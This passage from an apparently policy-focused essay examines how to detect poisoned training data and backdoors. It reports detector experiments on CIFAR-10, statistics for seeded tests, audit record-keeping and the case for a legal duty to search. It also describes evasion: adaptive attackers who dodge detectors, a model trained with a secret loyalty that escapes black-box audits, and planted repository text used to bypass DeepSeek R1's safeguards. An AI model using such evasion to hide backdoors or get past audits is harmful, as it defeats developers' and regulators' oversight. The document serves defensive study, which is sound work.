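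This doesn't apply to activation clustering, which looks for groups and doesn't measure how well a label fits its image. Its AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network to 0.122 with DINOv2.

The best detector against non-adaptive attacks compared each image with the average representation of every class and flagged the image if a class other than its labelled one fitted better. Dey and Islam deleted the flagged images, retrained the network and compared the results with SPECTRE's. The results are averages over three training runs.

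| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

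A network trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the class-average method removed the truck backdoor completely but not the dog one. To catch at least 90% of the poison in the truck attack, the class-average method discarded 69 clean images, while SPECTRE discarded 8,555.

A detection requirement that ranked detectors by AUROC would have favoured the worse defence against the dog attack. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the class-average method's 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average method. AUROC depends on the whole ranking of images, but the developer deletes only the images at the top.

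The class-average method was also the easiest to evade. When an attacker chose which labels to change in order to evade it, it found 1.4% of the changed labels in the dog attack, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of them. But a higher detection rate didn't always produce a measurably safer model. In a related test, one detector caught 45.0% of the changed labels and the retrained model had an attack success rate of 22.2%. The other caught 28.4%, and the rate was 24.2%, a difference too small to establish with three runs.

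The experiments used one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 was also trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10, so it may do worse on medical scans. These limits weaken the case for using DINOv2 everywhere. They matter less to the finding that detection scores can be misleading, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a detection requirement should also cover retraining results.

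### Finding 300 planted examples out of 300

In a seeded test, the auditor plants known poison in a copy of the training set and counts how much of it the detector finds. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, recommends a similar check called canary testing. The developer plants malicious samples that its filters should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

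Suppose the auditor plants 300 examples and the detector finds them all. If the detector's true miss rate for such examples were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. For m = 1%, that is 4.9%, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives limits for other results:

| Examples planted | Examples missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
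|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to poison like the planted examples. A detector that finds 300 planted stop signs with yellow squares could still miss any number of images with faint wave patterns or changed labels.

The calculation also assumes that the detector finds or misses each example independently, but some detectors, such as SCAn, tend to succeed or fail on a whole attack at once. For such a detector, 300 examples of one attack in one class are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones.

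An auditor who wants to limit the share of attacks that a detector misses therefore has to vary the attacks. If the detector passes 59 tests, with triggers and target classes drawn at random from a large collection, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than 5% of that collection, because a detector that failed on 5% would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing every test. For most of the detectors described earlier, each test requires training another network.

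In each test, the auditor should plant the smallest number of examples that still produces a working backdoor, because a detector that looks for groups may find a set of 300 planted examples but miss a set of 50. The developer's staff shouldn't know which examples are planted until they have submitted their list of flagged examples.

Even a very low miss rate may not be enough for a language model, because the attacker can plant more documents to compensate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison would need to poison only about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

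### One correct flag in 200

Any detection requirement also needs a limit on false positives, since a provider could otherwise reach a 100% detection rate by flagging every example. Even with a limit that looks strict, most of the flagged examples can be false alarms when poison is rare.

Suppose a training set of a million examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and the detector has SCR's average rates on CIFAR-10, about 99.7% detection and 2% false positives. It finds nearly all of the poisoned examples but also flags about 20,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

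This illustrates the effect of those rates but doesn't predict how SCR would perform on such a set. Yang and colleagues measured them at much higher poisoning rates, and SCR's class screening can prevent false alarms on clean data.

With a fixed 2% false-alarm rate, the number of flags is almost no evidence of whether anyone attacked the data. A clean set of a million examples would produce about 20,000 flags, and the poisoned one about 20,100. Even if every false alarm were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 140. A rule that made providers report every flagged example as a suspected attack would send the regulator about 20,000 false reports for a data set of this size.

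A developer who deletes every flagged example doesn't have to work out which ones are poisoned, and many developers could spare 2% of their data. Reviewing the flagged examples by hand at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, and reviewers miss most clean-label poison. But automatic deletion is risky because the false positives may be concentrated in a rare group, like the ostriches in the bird class. The auditor should therefore ask for the false-positive rate in each class and, for a medical system, in each patient group.

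### What the developer should record

An auditor who arrives after training can check only what the developer kept. The table is a proposal for a minimum record.

| Record | What the auditor can check | Can someone else repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version and hashes | Whether these are the files the developer searched | Yes, with the files |
| Source and date of each example | Whether the listed sources exist and supplied the data | Partly, because web pages change |
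| Detector, code version, settings and trained network | Whether the detector flags the same examples again | Yes, with the data and enough computing power |
| Assumed poisoning rate, and what it is a percentage of | Whether it fits what each supplier could have altered | No, it is a judgement, but the auditor can rerun the detector with other values |
| Origin of the clean reference set and who verified it | Whether an attacker could have reached it | Partly, because a new inspection may miss the same poison |
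| Flagged examples and what the developer did with each | Whether it deleted them, and why it kept any | Yes, if it kept copies |
| Seeded tests, including the planted examples | Detection and false-positive rates | Yes |
| Retraining results | Clean accuracy, and attack success for planted triggers | Yes, at the cost of a training run |

The retraining results can include an attack success rate only for planted triggers, not for a real one that nobody has found.

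A report should specify a detector's settings as well as its name, because the same detector can perform very differently under different settings. When Dey and Islam first used SPECTRE to select 2,728 images from the whole training set in the dog attack, it caught 23.3% of the poison. Selecting the same number from the target class alone caught 80.5%. The scores weren't comparable between classes, so most of the images deleted in the first run came from the wrong ones.

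NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US security agencies and their partners, covers part of this record. It recommends digitally signing the dataset when it arrives and logging every lasting edit in an append-only, cryptographically signed database. It also advises developers not to store suspicious data, which conflicts with keeping flagged examples for an auditor. Holding those examples in a separate quarantine that no training run can read would serve both purposes.

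Hashes show which files the developer searched, but a dishonest developer could train on different ones. *PoTS* (2025) describes a way to verify the training steps of a language model. The method reliably detected backdoor attacks that poisoned as little as 10% of the data. The checks are expensive, at 30% of the cost of training, and many of the attacks described earlier need to poison far less than 10%.

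The work needed to repeat Dey and Islam's results varies widely. They published their code, 72 run configurations and three of their four poisoned label sets. Checking a detection score takes less than a second once the representations are computed, whereas checking a retrained model takes a full training run. They left out the label set for the dog attack, so their clearest results take the most work to reproduce from scratch.

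Some of this record should stay private. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filtering algorithms confidential, because an attacker who knows them can adjust the poisoned data until it passes the filter. The developer could give the details to the auditor and publish only the results. The seeded test should still assume that the attacker knows the detector, because the details could leak.

### When the auditor cannot see the data

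Developers often treat training data as a trade secret, and some of it is personal. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish written descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which can mean asking whether a particular item is included, seeing a sample or seeing everything. They conclude that outsiders can rarely verify a written description without the data. This would apply to a provider's statement that it "filtered the data for poisoning".

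An auditor can check some records by sampling. If the auditor traces 300 randomly chosen examples to their stated sources and finds no errors, then by the same calculation as for the seeded test, probably fewer than about 1% of the source records are wrong. But a random sample will probably miss rare poison. If 100 examples in a million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of containing any of them.

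The auditor can instead run the test where the data is held. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments where they can run tests without copying anything out. An auditor could bring in a detector and a set of planted examples, and take out only the counts. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

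An auditor without access to the training data can still test the finished model. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) looks for a backdoor's target class without the training set or any knowledge of the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does something similar for fine-tuned language models in which a kind of task, rather than a phrase, activates the planted content. Such tests can reveal problems that a data search missed, but they can also fail where a data search would succeed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* trained models to favour a particular party in narrow circumstances. Monitoring the dataset detected this, while methods that used only the models' answers had difficulty.

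*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does not use the provider's data. A consumer-protection authority poses as a customer, supplies its own clean dataset and asks a company to train a classifier on it. The authority has already trained fewer than 30 models, some clean and some with backdoors, and measures whether the company's model is unusually far from the clean ones. The method often separated clean and backdoored models completely. It tests whether a training company inserts backdoors into its customers' models, so it would not detect poison that an outsider had added to data the company collected itself.

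### Should the law require a search?

Most of the published debate concerns AI audits in general rather than a legal duty to search for poisoned data. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check leading developers and make sure no gap opens between ordinary information security and threats such as data poisoning. They suggest using government purchasing rules to speed adoption. Banerjee and Aarne agree that market incentives are too weak, but prefer voluntary NIST standards to mandatory audits so that each company can choose protections that suit its risks. After a two-year voluntary phase, they would consider compulsory attack exercises for some developers, such as those with large federal contracts.

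The best argument for requiring detection is that many attacks are crude. Several detectors reliably find examples that pair a conspicuous trigger with a false label, but a developer that never searches its training set will miss even these. Attacks also now happen outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1's developer used for training, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

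When attackers know about a check, evading it can force them to use a weaker attack. In Dey and Islam's adaptive tests on the dog attack, deleting suspicious images lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to between about 14% and 24%. That implies a success rate below 30% even without the deletions, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the detectors, so most of the protection came from the limits attackers had to accept to evade detection.

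Source records could also deter some attackers. A contractor or data supplier who knows that the developer can trace every example has more to lose than someone who edits a public website anonymously. This effect is plausible, but none of these works measures it. The stronger reason to keep records is still that they are useful after an incident.

The main objection is that such a requirement could give false assurance. A customer might take "passed a poisoning audit" to mean that the model has no backdoor. ISACA's *The EU AI Act Has Teeth Now Comes the Hard Part*, an article from a professional association for auditors, warns that passing a compliance assessment doesn't make a system secure, and that the system in use may no longer be the one the auditor assessed. Precise reporting would reduce this risk, although a sales department could still shorten the claim. For example, a reader can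 interpret "The detector found 300 of 300 planted examples of these four attacks in dataset version 12", and an auditor can withdraw it when the data change.

The extra computing time is a weaker objection for small image classifiers than for language models. In Dey and Islam's tests, searching with DINOv2 and then training took 1.08 times as long as training alone. SPECTRE took twice as long as training alone, because the developer had to train one network before the search and another after it. A seeded test with 59 separate attacks would take far longer if each attack needed its own network, and nobody will retrain a leading language model even once for an audit. A law could ask for fewer tests where a backdoor would do little harm, and accept tests on smaller models trained on the same data. Those results may not carry over to the full model, so the auditor should report which model they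 tested.

Companies have good reason not to publish their training data, but secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an audit, since they already show confidential records to financial auditors under strict terms. The harder problem is that auditors holding details of many companies' detectors would be attractive targets for attackers.

On this evidence, a legal duty to keep the records in the table is easier to justify than a minimum detection rate. Records are fairly cheap to keep, an auditor can check most of them, and they remain useful even if the detector works poorly. For high-risk image classifiers, a law could also require a seeded test and publication of the result, without a pass mark at first. Regulators would then learn how well detectors work on real training sets, which they can't learn from the experiments on CIFAR-10. For language-model pre-training, no detector has yet been shown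 to find a few hundred ordinary-looking documents among many millions, so a required detection rate would mostly test whether the provider can recognise the test examples.
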